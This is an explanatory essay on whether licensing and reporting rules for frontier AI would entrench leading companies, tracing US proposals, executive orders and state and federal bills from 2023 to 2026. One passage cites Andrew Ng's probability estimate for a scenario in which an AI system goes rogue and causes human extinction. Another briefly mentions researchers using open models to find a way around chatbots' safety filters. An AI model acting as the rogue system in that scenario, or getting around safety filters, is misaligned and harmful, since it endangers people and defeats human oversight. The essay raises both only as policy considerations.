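# The open-source case that licensing frontier AI would entrench incumbents

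## The 2023 licensing proposals and the open-source objection

In AI policy, licensing means requiring developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model. Licensing proposals reached the US Congress in 2023, and advocates of openly released models objected that licences would protect the companies already in the lead. Critics have since raised the same objection to weaker rules, including reporting requirements, under which a developer must tell the government about a model but does not need permission.

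The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Since nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, laws often define the category by the amount of computation used in training. This is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and a compute threshold is the amount above which legal duties apply. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its code and data are public. Most people in the 2023 debate called such models "open source", though many software developers define that term more strictly. Incumbents are the companies already leading the market, here mainly the developers of the strongest closed models. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests.

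### What the proposals asked for

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told senators that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities, The Washington Times (2023) reported. He also proposed a new federal agency to license and audit models, according to Fortune (2025). He said he did not want to slow down startups or open-source efforts, but Fortune (2023) quoted him as adding, "We still need them to comply with things."

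Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that heard Altman, released a legislative framework in September. Under the version Blumenthal's office published, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had been on the market since March. To get a licence, a company would have to run programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the oversight body could audit it.

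*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published that July by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), made the fullest case for regulation. They proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators, and some way to make developers comply. Licensing is one of several ways they discuss, along with voluntary certification and a supervisory authority that penalises violations after the fact. Under a deployment licence, much as in drug approval, a developer would have to show that it met the standards before releasing a model. A development licence would apply earlier, because someone could steal or leak a model before release. Its conditions might include security against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches look inadequate. Unlike the two senators, they thought that licensing the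 systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

Some of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and others at universities and think tanks. According to a note on the first page, not every author endorses every claim. Critics who suspected the incumbents' influence could easily point to the company affiliations, though the paper also discusses the danger of entrenchment more candidly than most of what its opponents wrote.

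### The joint statement and the AI Alliance

The best-known reply was Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which came at the end of October 2023, in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit, and drew 1,821 signatures. The signatories grant that people can abuse open models, but say the same is true of proprietary ones. They argue that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and they call the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection from society-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst." They also argue that rushing towards the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power in ways that hurt competition and innovation. One of their stated aims is to lower barriers to entry for new developers.

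Some signatories had a commercial stake in open models, among them Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, Julien Chaumond of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Many others had no obvious stake, including the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the security researcher Bruce Schneier, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister.

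The statement does not use the word "licensing" or specify which regulation would be the wrong kind, and its signatories say they hold different views on how to manage and release open models. The number of signatories therefore measures support for openness as a route to safety, though it is easy to miscite as a count of people opposed to licences.

Individual signatories made the objection explicit. A week later, Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, argued in a submission to a Senate forum (Surman 2023, *AI Insight Forum*) that a restrictive licensing regime would disadvantage small firms, startups and open-source developers by making a few dominant companies "AI's gatekeepers". He still wanted binding rules, including for small and open developers. The day before the submission, Surman and a co-author had made a similar point in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), drawing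 on the judgement of the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that licensing would increase concentration and might worsen AI risks.

To support the claim about scrutiny, Surman cited researchers who had used open models to develop a method for testing language models' safety filters. The method also worked on popular proprietary chatbots, which helps anyone trying to audit closed systems. But the example also shows that open weights helped people find a way around safety filters, so it supports the worry about misuse nearly as well as it supports openness.

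In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, an organisation for supporters of open AI development. Its more than 50 founding members and collaborators included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, Oracle, Dell, Sony, Hugging Face, Stability AI, the Linux Foundation, CERN, NASA and many universities, but not OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, described it as an apparent attempt to challenge the perceived dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Its founding objectives are mostly technical and cover evaluation tools, open models, hardware and skills. The only one that touches on law is to inform the public and policymakers about "precision regulation for AI", a phrase the founders did not define in the announcement. They took no position on licensing in any of the objectives.

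### The charge of capture

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further than the joint statement in a post on October 29, 2023, which DailyAI reproduced. He accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun argued that if regulation drove open-source AI out of existence, a small number of companies on the US West Coast and in China would control the AI platforms, and through them what people read and see.

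Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who had also signed the joint statement, told an Australian newspaper that large technology companies that would rather not compete with open source were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2023). In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng identified licensing and burdensome reporting requirements as the means, saying they would "pull up the ladder" behind established companies. Ng allowed that some of the people promoting these fears were sincere.

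Hassabis denied in a CNBC interview that Google DeepMind was trying to achieve regulatory capture (NBC Chicago, *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*).

There is some evidence that incumbents wanted licensing to protect themselves from competition. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had explained the company's turn away from open release by saying that safety was not yet "as salient a reason" as competition, a remark Fortune quoted. But he was explaining why OpenAI kept its own models closed, not arguing that the state should close other companies' models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), but an incumbent would do that whether it wanted protection or simply thought the framework sensible. By May 2025,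 Altman was asking the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down", as Fortune reported. This fits poorly with a simple account of regulatory capture, in which a leading company should want more protection as rivals multiply, but it is consistent with a company adjusting to the politics of the day.

The accusers also had interests at stake. Meta was building its AI strategy on models it gave away, and Ng's firm, AI Fund, backs startups. Technology leaders on both sides were "lobbying hard to make sure the new rules work in their favour", according to The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023). LeCun made much the same charge again in a keynote at the 2026 UN Open Source Week, as summarised by Belshaw in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026).

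The motives behind a rule are a weaker guide to its effects than either camp suggests. A company may have selfish reasons for wanting a rule that would prevent a disaster, and people with no stake in the outcome may write one that leaves three firms in control of the market. It is more useful to ask how a licence would concentrate the market.

### Three routes to entrenchment

The critics argue that licensing would entrench incumbents through fixed compliance costs, a licensing body that incumbents can influence, and requirements that an openly released model cannot meet. They seldom distinguish these three mechanisms.

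The most familiar concern is fixed costs. Smaller firms don't pay proportionally less for risk assessments, outside testers and incident reporting. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, it would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and 5% at one with $100 million. Anderljung and colleagues accept the problem and suggest subsidies for smaller organisations. Ng would avoid it by regulating applications instead of models, with duties that grow with the number of users, since organisations with many users can usually afford compliance. How much the cost matters depends on which developers the rule covers. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create, and a developer with that budget can pay for an audit. A startup that fine-tunes an existing model, training it further at a small fraction of the original cost, may not be able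 to.

Even if compliance were free, somebody would have to decide who gets a licence, and the people who understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a licensing regime could centralise power with the licensed companies, and that a regulator short of expertise is vulnerable to capture. Their remedies include independent expertise, staff rotation, cooling-off periods for officials who leave to join the industry, and a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. A writer at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thinks some form of licensing will probably be needed but sees a clear conflict of interest in companies helping to set its terms. The proposed safeguards are standard, and they deal better with staff moving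 between government and industry than with the regulator's dependence on companies for knowledge. A reporting requirement leaves much less to capture, because no official can refuse permission.

The last mechanism applies only to open models, and neither subsidies nor honest officials would remove it. For models with some severe risks, Anderljung and colleagues propose safeguards that include identity checks on users, limits on fine-tuning, close monitoring after release and the ability to withdraw a model at short notice. A developer can do all of this if it runs the model on its own servers, but none of it once it has published the weights, because copies then sit on other people's machines. A licence with those conditions would effectively ban open release of the models it covers, even if the law never mentioned open release.

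People worried about safety see this as deliberate, because they consider the inability to recall a model to be the hazard. Anderljung and colleagues point to LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared only with approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. The next month a Stanford team spent less than $600 fine-tuning it on outputs from an OpenAI model, a technique called distillation, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. The copy did not match the original. Anderljung and colleagues compare delaying open release to security researchers withholding news of a software flaw until the manufacturer has fixed it. They also call open-sourcing AI models potentially "an important public good", and would restrict it only for frontier models.

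The disagreement over open release depends largely on how dangerous the models are. Ng estimated the probability of one scenario, an AI takeover that ends in human extinction within a century. The estimate gave less than 1 in 1,000 to a leading system going rogue with such a goal, less than 1 in 100 to other systems failing to stop it, and less than 1 in 100 to its gaining the means, which multiply to less than 1 in 10 million. Ng offered the calculation as an illustration of method and called its assumptions debatable. It also covers only this scenario, while the licensing proposals were based at least as much on the risk of people misusing models for biological weapons and cyberattacks. On those risks, Ng argued qualitatively that laboratory work is hard and that defenders benefit when flaws become known.

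### A high line, and whether it would hold

The earliest safety-side answer to the entrenchment argument is that licensing was never meant for most developers. A week after Altman's testimony, Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that could inspect and restrict efforts above a certain level of capability or compute. They wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The exemption depends on what a model can do, so a small company or volunteer project with a sufficiently powerful model would still fall under the authority.

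If the threshold stays high, the exemption is a good answer to the objection about fixed costs, because the firms least able to pay would owe nothing. But within six months in 2023, the threshold was put in three different places, so a developer of open models could have got different answers about whether the exemption applied. OpenAI's proposal covered systems far more capable than those of 2023. Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4 as their example, and the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety legislation, "wholeheartedly" backed licences for models like it. The White House's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for a reporting requirement.

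A deeper difficulty is that open projects could soon outgrow the exemption. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that competitors commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. If a legislature set the threshold just above today's best models, the leading companies would cross it first and get their licences. Open projects would reach it a year or two later and lose their exemption just as they became serious competitors. The legislature could keep them exempt by raising the threshold as the frontier advanced, but it would then be exempting models as capable as those it had recently considered dangerous enough to license. Better defences might justify that in some cases. Otherwise the exemption would last only as long as open models stayed well behind, and nothing in OpenAI's proposal suggests that it was meant to last longer.

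### Whether openness would disperse power

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, critics of concentrated power in the technology industry, object to the open-source case on the grounds that openness alone does not undo concentration. Free weights spare a startup the expense of training a model, but they do not give it the hardware to run that model or the means to train the next one. The startup can compete in products, but it depends on large companies continuing to find it worthwhile to publish their weights.

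Mozilla conceded part of this in November 2023, writing that open source can further consolidate power "if it's not done right". Surman warned senators about companies that use talk of openness as a facade, and wanted the law to treat a small non-profit differently from a large company that releases models as part of its business strategy.

Meta and IBM are themselves very large companies, and Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, asked whether their AI Alliance, too, might end up benefiting incumbents. Lazzaro noted that researchers had called Meta's description of its Llama 2 model as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". IBM's vice president for AI research told Lazzaro that the Alliance did not yet have a view on what "open" meant. Lazzaro did find some balance in the membership, which included CERN, the Linux Foundation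 and more than a dozen academic institutions as well as Meta. Meta's interest in defeating licences does not make the argument against them wrong, but it is a reason to ask which open developers a given rule would hurt, since Meta could absorb compliance costs that a university lab could not.

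## The 2023 executive order's reporting threshold

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which mostly directed federal agencies to write reports about AI. Section 4.2, the part relevant to the entrenchment argument, required developers of the largest models to report to the government but did not require them to get a licence.

### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that work across many contexts and do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

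A company had to tell the government about its training activities and plans, and how it protected them from attack. It had to report who owned and held the model weights and how the weights were protected. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what it had done in response. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

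The Commerce Department could set the technical conditions for these duties and was to update them regularly. Until it set them, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The duties also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Section 4.2 of the order did not let officials block or delay a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who believes advanced AI could kill everyone, read the whole order and concluded in *On the Executive Order* (2023) that above the threshold you must report the training run and your safety precautions "but can do what you want".

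### The price of crossing 10^26

A training run at the order's main threshold of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million in computing, before salaries and failed experiments. This assumes that an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training and rents for $2 an hour. The run would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. The compute researcher Lennart Heim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimated that the order's threshold for computing clusters was equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. With that many chips, the run would take about 58 days.

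In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reporting (Federal Register, 2024). Developers would notify the bureau each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer its questions. A developer with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven further quarters. The bureau defined "company" to include universities, research centres and any organised group of people, so a volunteer open-source project would not have been exempt.

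The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and called them all "well-resourced technology companies". It estimated that the paperwork would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $1 million at an assumed $200 an hour. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours and about $67,000 each, or 0.05% of the compute cost of one training run at the reporting threshold. A single company doing all 5,000 hours would spend less than 1% of that compute cost.

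These estimates came from the agency that wanted the rule, so they may be low. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, each of the 15 companies would pay only about 0.5% of the cost of one training run. The bureau concluded that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, which it defined as those with at most $47 million in annual revenue. A training run at the reporting threshold would cost a firm at that limit about three years' revenue.

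Mowshowitz had made the same argument without the figures. In *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023), he wrote that the reports were not very burdensome compared with the cost of that much compute, and challenged critics to name a hard part. He added that if a developer could not assemble the information, he would not trust it to take the safety measures that such a large model needs. The fixed-cost objection to licensing has little force against a reporting requirement with a threshold of 10^26.

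### The lower line for biology

On the same assumptions, a 10^23 run takes only about 69,000 chip-hours and costs about $140,000, which a startup or a well-funded university lab can afford. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, used about three times that much compute. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models of all kinds had probably passed 10^23 by May 2025. ESM3, a protein model from the small startup EvolutionaryScale, probably exceeds the order's threshold for biology models.

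If a biology developer spent the same 333 hours on paperwork, the $67,000 bill would be nearly half its compute cost. That may overstate the burden, because Commerce left biology models to a separate survey and might have asked their developers fewer questions. But because of that separate survey, the bureau's estimate of zero to 15 companies and its finding that small businesses would be largely unaffected did not cover biology developers. It was also unclear whether developers had to report biology models with fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The order's definition suggests not, but its interim threshold applied to "any model" above it.

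Katie Link, who worked on biomedical AI at Hugging Face, worried about the order's effect on biological research and open science. Link thought the hardest part of making a bioweapon was the laboratory work, which remained difficult, slow and unpredictable. Mowshowitz did not expect registration to matter much and asked, "so what if Google registers the next AlphaFold", referring to Google DeepMind's protein-structure model. That is a fair point about Google, but a ten-person lab has no compliance department to handle registration.

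The order's biology threshold was therefore the part most likely to burden small developers, though the order's best-known critics said little about it. But that burden would fall mostly on scientific research. A protein model does not compete with ChatGPT, so the reporting requirement would do little to protect the companies that lead in general-purpose models.

### Capture, broad definitions and fine-tuning

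Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, called the order "a clear case of regulatory capture" in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023). He compared it to an imaginary rule that let only IBM build large databases, under regulations IBM had helped to write. He did not know where the compute thresholds came from, but guessed that people testifying before Congress had proposed numbers that would not interfere with their own plans. He also counted 29 senior officials with a role in overseeing AI, and thought that only the largest companies could deal with so many.

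The large companies certainly had access to the White House. Le (2024), in *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*, notes that Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and that the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July. But the 10^26 threshold would have protected the leading companies poorly, because they were among the most likely to cross it first, while smaller rivals below it had nothing to report. Agustin Lebron, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expected the threshold to embolden OpenAI's competitors for this reason. Sinofsky's point about the 29 officials is a stronger argument against the order as a whole than against section 4.2, since a developer reporting a model would deal with Commerce.

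Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden an open letter a few days after he signed the order. The signatories included Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). In Le's summary, they objected that the term "dual-use foundation model" was so broad that small companies would face heavy reporting duties. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said reporting would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. The firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz later told Axios (*AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

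The definition is broad, especially where it covers models that someone could "easily" modify to do something dangerous, but in practice the compute thresholds exempted nearly everyone from reporting. The signatories had more reason to worry about Commerce's power to change those thresholds, although the department kept the threshold of 10^26 operations when it proposed its rule in 2024.

Another critic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that the order essentially banned fully open models with more than 10 billion parameters, because developers had to report how they protected the weights. Mowshowitz replied that a developer could report having posted the weights online for anyone to download. He was right about the order, since a developer can truthfully report having no safeguards. A licence, however, can require safeguards that an openly released model cannot have.

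In the Washington Examiner's *Biden’s AI executive order slams small entities* (2023), software engineer Dylan Dean pointed out that the order did not say whether the compute count was cumulative. If it was, a small firm that fine-tuned someone else's model might have to count the compute already spent on that model and so exceed the reporting threshold.

The gap made no difference for the models Dean had in mind. Meta trained its largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the 10^26 threshold. But if a developer openly released a model that had passed 10^26, a cumulative count would put everyone who fine-tuned it over the threshold too.

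Commerce's 2024 proposal mostly closed the gap. The bureau included fine-tuning in its definition of training, but it applied the reporting duty to anyone "conducting" a run of more than 10^26 operations. This most naturally means that a firm would count only the operations in its own run, though the bureau did not say so outright. Later bills that set compute thresholds addressed fine-tuning explicitly.

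### A fixed line as computing gets cheaper

In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz, Andrew Ng accepted that the order "isn't currently stifling startups and open source" but thought it was a step in that direction. He argued that small companies without big compliance teams would reach the threshold as computing became cheaper, and that governments tend to make reporting requirements more burdensome over time.

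Ng was right that more models would cross the line. The first model that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated at more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its estimates were very uncertain, as the range between its slower and faster scenarios shows:

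| Start of year | Conservative scenario | Median | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These projections cover notable, publicly known models and count a base model and its later variants as one. There is no firm public count of developers now above the threshold, but there are presumably fewer developers than models, because a leading company trains several. It is also unclear whether any open-weight model has passed 10^26 operations, because many developers do not publish their training compute.

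It is more doubtful that the threshold would ever have applied to small companies. If the price of compute fell to a tenth of the assumed level, a training run at 10^26 operations would still cost about $14 million. A newcomer could cross the threshold quickly, as xAI did after its founding in 2023, but xAI needed enormous funding to do so. Cost alone would have kept the companies Ng worried about below the threshold for years, and for longer if Commerce had raised it.

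The bureau expected its updates to limit the number of additional companies affected. It cited Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) to show that all or virtually all models in use fell below the threshold. In it, Epoch also warned that thresholds might need to rise as more models crossed them.

Mowshowitz doubted that raising the threshold would be safe. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same compute, so later models trained with 10^26 operations will be more dangerous than earlier ones. He thought the threshold might even need to be lowered, and that the developer of an obviously harmless model could file a report of a few lines. A given amount of compute does become more ordinary over time, as Ng feared, but it also produces more capable models. A regulator who keeps the threshold fixed therefore accepts more reports in return for not missing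 dangerous models.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024) that a compute threshold might miss high-performing models while burdening open-source projects. But if the threshold misses those models, the developers who avoid reporting are those who get strong results from little compute, and many of them are likely to be challengers.

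### Whether reporting led to licensing

*What the executive order means for openness in AI* (2023), by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, is the most useful assessment of the order from people who favour openness. Narayanan and Kapoor were already critics of licensing. The three judged the order good news for openness on balance, because it contained no licensing or liability provisions and every open model released by then was well below the 10^26 threshold. They also liked its instructions to promote competition and give academics more computing resources. They doubted that compute could predict how risky an individual model was, but thought that reports might give the government a better overall picture.

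They did see a danger in the registry of large models, which "might be a stepping stone for licensing or liability requirements". The fear was reasonable, because some supporters of the order hoped for that. Mowshowitz wanted developers eventually to have to show that highly capable models were safe, and accepted that this might rule out open release above some level. A reader commenting on his post thought that the order's definitions mattered more than its demands, because terms such as "model weights" and "compute thresholds" would make it easier for officials to write new rules.

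The prediction failed in the short term. The order called for a public consultation on open-weight models. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, carried it out and in 2024 found too little evidence to justify restricting model weights, though it wanted the government to keep that option for future models. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, four months after Commerce proposed its reporting rule.

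This was a weak test, because the reporting requirement lasted only 15 months. According to Epoch's data, no developer released a notable model above 10^26 operations in that time; Grok-3 came out the month after the revocation. Companies still had to report their plans and clusters, and Commerce had sent a mandatory survey to likely developers in January 2024. But the requirement ended before officials had received years of reports from a growing number of companies, which is when one would expect pressure for stricter rules. The revocation shows that a president can end such a requirement as easily as another president created it. Sinofsky had complained about that instability in 2023, but it also makes a steady slide into licensing less likely.

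Licensing came back into discussion in 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos model had proved very good at finding security flaws in software. For several weeks, people in Washington discussed an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves new drugs. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* (2026) says the Trump administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models. The 2023 reporting requirement had been gone for more than a year by then, so it is unlikely to have been the main cause.

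Trump postponed an AI order in May after the industry objected. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), the opponents reportedly included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, while OpenAI was said to support the order. Incumbents were thus on both sides. If Musk and Zuckerberg did change the outcome, two of the richest people in the industry used their influence to weaken a rule, a kind of capture that the open-source critics seldom discuss.

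Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to frontier models. Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) reported that the order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models. Officials are to use classified benchmarks of what a model can do, rather than its training compute, to identify the models the order covers. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

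Ng, who had opposed mandatory reports in 2023, called the new order "a reasonable compromise" in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026). He found it helpful for companies to share their models with the government voluntarily, and accepted that attackers might exploit flaws before defenders could fix them. Early access to a model can reveal far more than a quarterly report, so his support suggests that he objected more to compulsion than to how much the government learned.

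The idea of a stepping stone has continued under the new president. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that, despite the disclaimer, the new order creates a government benchmark for telling when a model has become dangerous, which a workable mandatory system would need. A company that wants federal contracts could also find it hard to refuse voluntary access. But a developer that declines can still release a model, which a licensing system would not allow.

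## Thresholds in two bills: California's SB 1047 and the federal FRONTIER Act

In 2024, while the executive order was still in force, California's legislature used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in a bill that imposed much heavier duties. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047.

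### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing would have cost more than $100 million at market prices. At the prices assumed for the executive order, a run of that size cost about $140 million, so the dollar test excluded almost nobody in 2024, but it would have mattered more as prices fell. At a tenth of that price, a developer could have used about 7 × 10^26 operations before the bill covered its model. This largely answers Andrew Ng's worry that cheaper computing would push small companies over a fixed threshold. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that from 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar amounts. Those would have risen only with inflation.

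The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model counted as the developer of a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning.

SB 1047 required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and take reasonable care to prevent one. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, the developer would also have needed a yearly outside audit. The bill did not create a licensing system, since no official had to approve a model in advance.

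The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the compute threshold, those maximums would be about $14 million and $42 million. A court could also award damages.

Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls, so a company that had published its weights would not have needed a way to switch off copies on other people's machines. But the duty of reasonable care covered unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, no matter who was running them. Because an open developer can't monitor or cut off users after release, it would have had to show that it took enough care before releasing the weights. The bill was therefore harder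 on open developers even where the paperwork was the same.

### The objections and the veto

Mozilla objected to SB 1047 in a 2024 statement. It welcomed some of Wiener's changes, but thought AI was already becoming closed and concentrated in a few large companies, and that the bill would speed this up, hurt the open-source community and make AI less safe. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener that the bill would burden startups because its thresholds were arbitrary and could shift. The firm expected training costs to rise, which would push more startups over the $100 million threshold.

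The usual reply was that almost no startup came close to the thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, told developers below the dollar thresholds that the law "does not apply to you, at all", apart from some whistleblower protections. This is a good answer to Andreessen Horowitz, because although the compute threshold could change, the dollar minimum was fixed, and any startup above it could afford an audit.

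It is a weaker answer to Mozilla. If the liability rules led Meta to stop publishing weights, a startup that had no obligations under the bill would still lose the model it built on. This was not yet a problem in 2024. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which was well under the threshold, though the next generation could easily have crossed it.

Wiener accused Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator of spreading inaccurate claims, including that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee harm. He also made substantial concessions. An earlier version of the bill put a new Frontier Model Division in charge of oversight, according to a California Assembly summary. In August he dropped the division, removed criminal penalties for perjury, lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", and added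 the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. The final text required a nine-member board to approve changes to the thresholds. One seat was reserved for the open-source community, and no member could hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main complaint was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Open-source advocates had opposed the bill for nearly the opposite reason, fearing that it would hurt small developers.

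Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic, after winning several amendments, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a challenger, supported it. These positions suggest that most of the leading companies didn't expect the bill to protect them, which counts against the claim that incumbents design safety rules to keep rivals out.

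Large AI companies' opposition to SB 1047 is weak evidence against the claim that the bill would have entrenched them. A company can oppose a rule that costs it money even if the rule costs its rivals more, particularly if it expects to win without the rule. Meta's opposition is no evidence either way, since it was the largest publisher of open weights and had the most to lose from liability for other people's copies of its models. OpenAI said it preferred federal regulation, but it may have sincerely wanted uniform rules or hoped that Congress would do nothing.

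### The FRONTIER Act, tier by tier

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and went further than SB 1047 in sparing small developers. A California Assembly analysis describes it as "very light-touch". Developers above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and a report on each model they release. Other developers above the compute threshold have to disclose less.

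The federal bill H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), develops this idea. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. It adds up revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

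| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A public safety framework; a yearly outside audit of whether the company follows it; registration and a fee; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
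| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which reports at least every six months |

An auditor in the large tier checks whether a company follows its own framework. An IVO in the top tier also judges whether the framework is good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the two roles to checking that a student answered the question and judging whether the argument holds up.

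Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license IVOs, assessors that show they are competent and independent of the AI industry, and revoke the licences of those that do poor work. Large developers would need a current registration to train or operate a frontier model. This differs from a licence because the bill gives officials no power to refuse registration to a company that files its details and pays.

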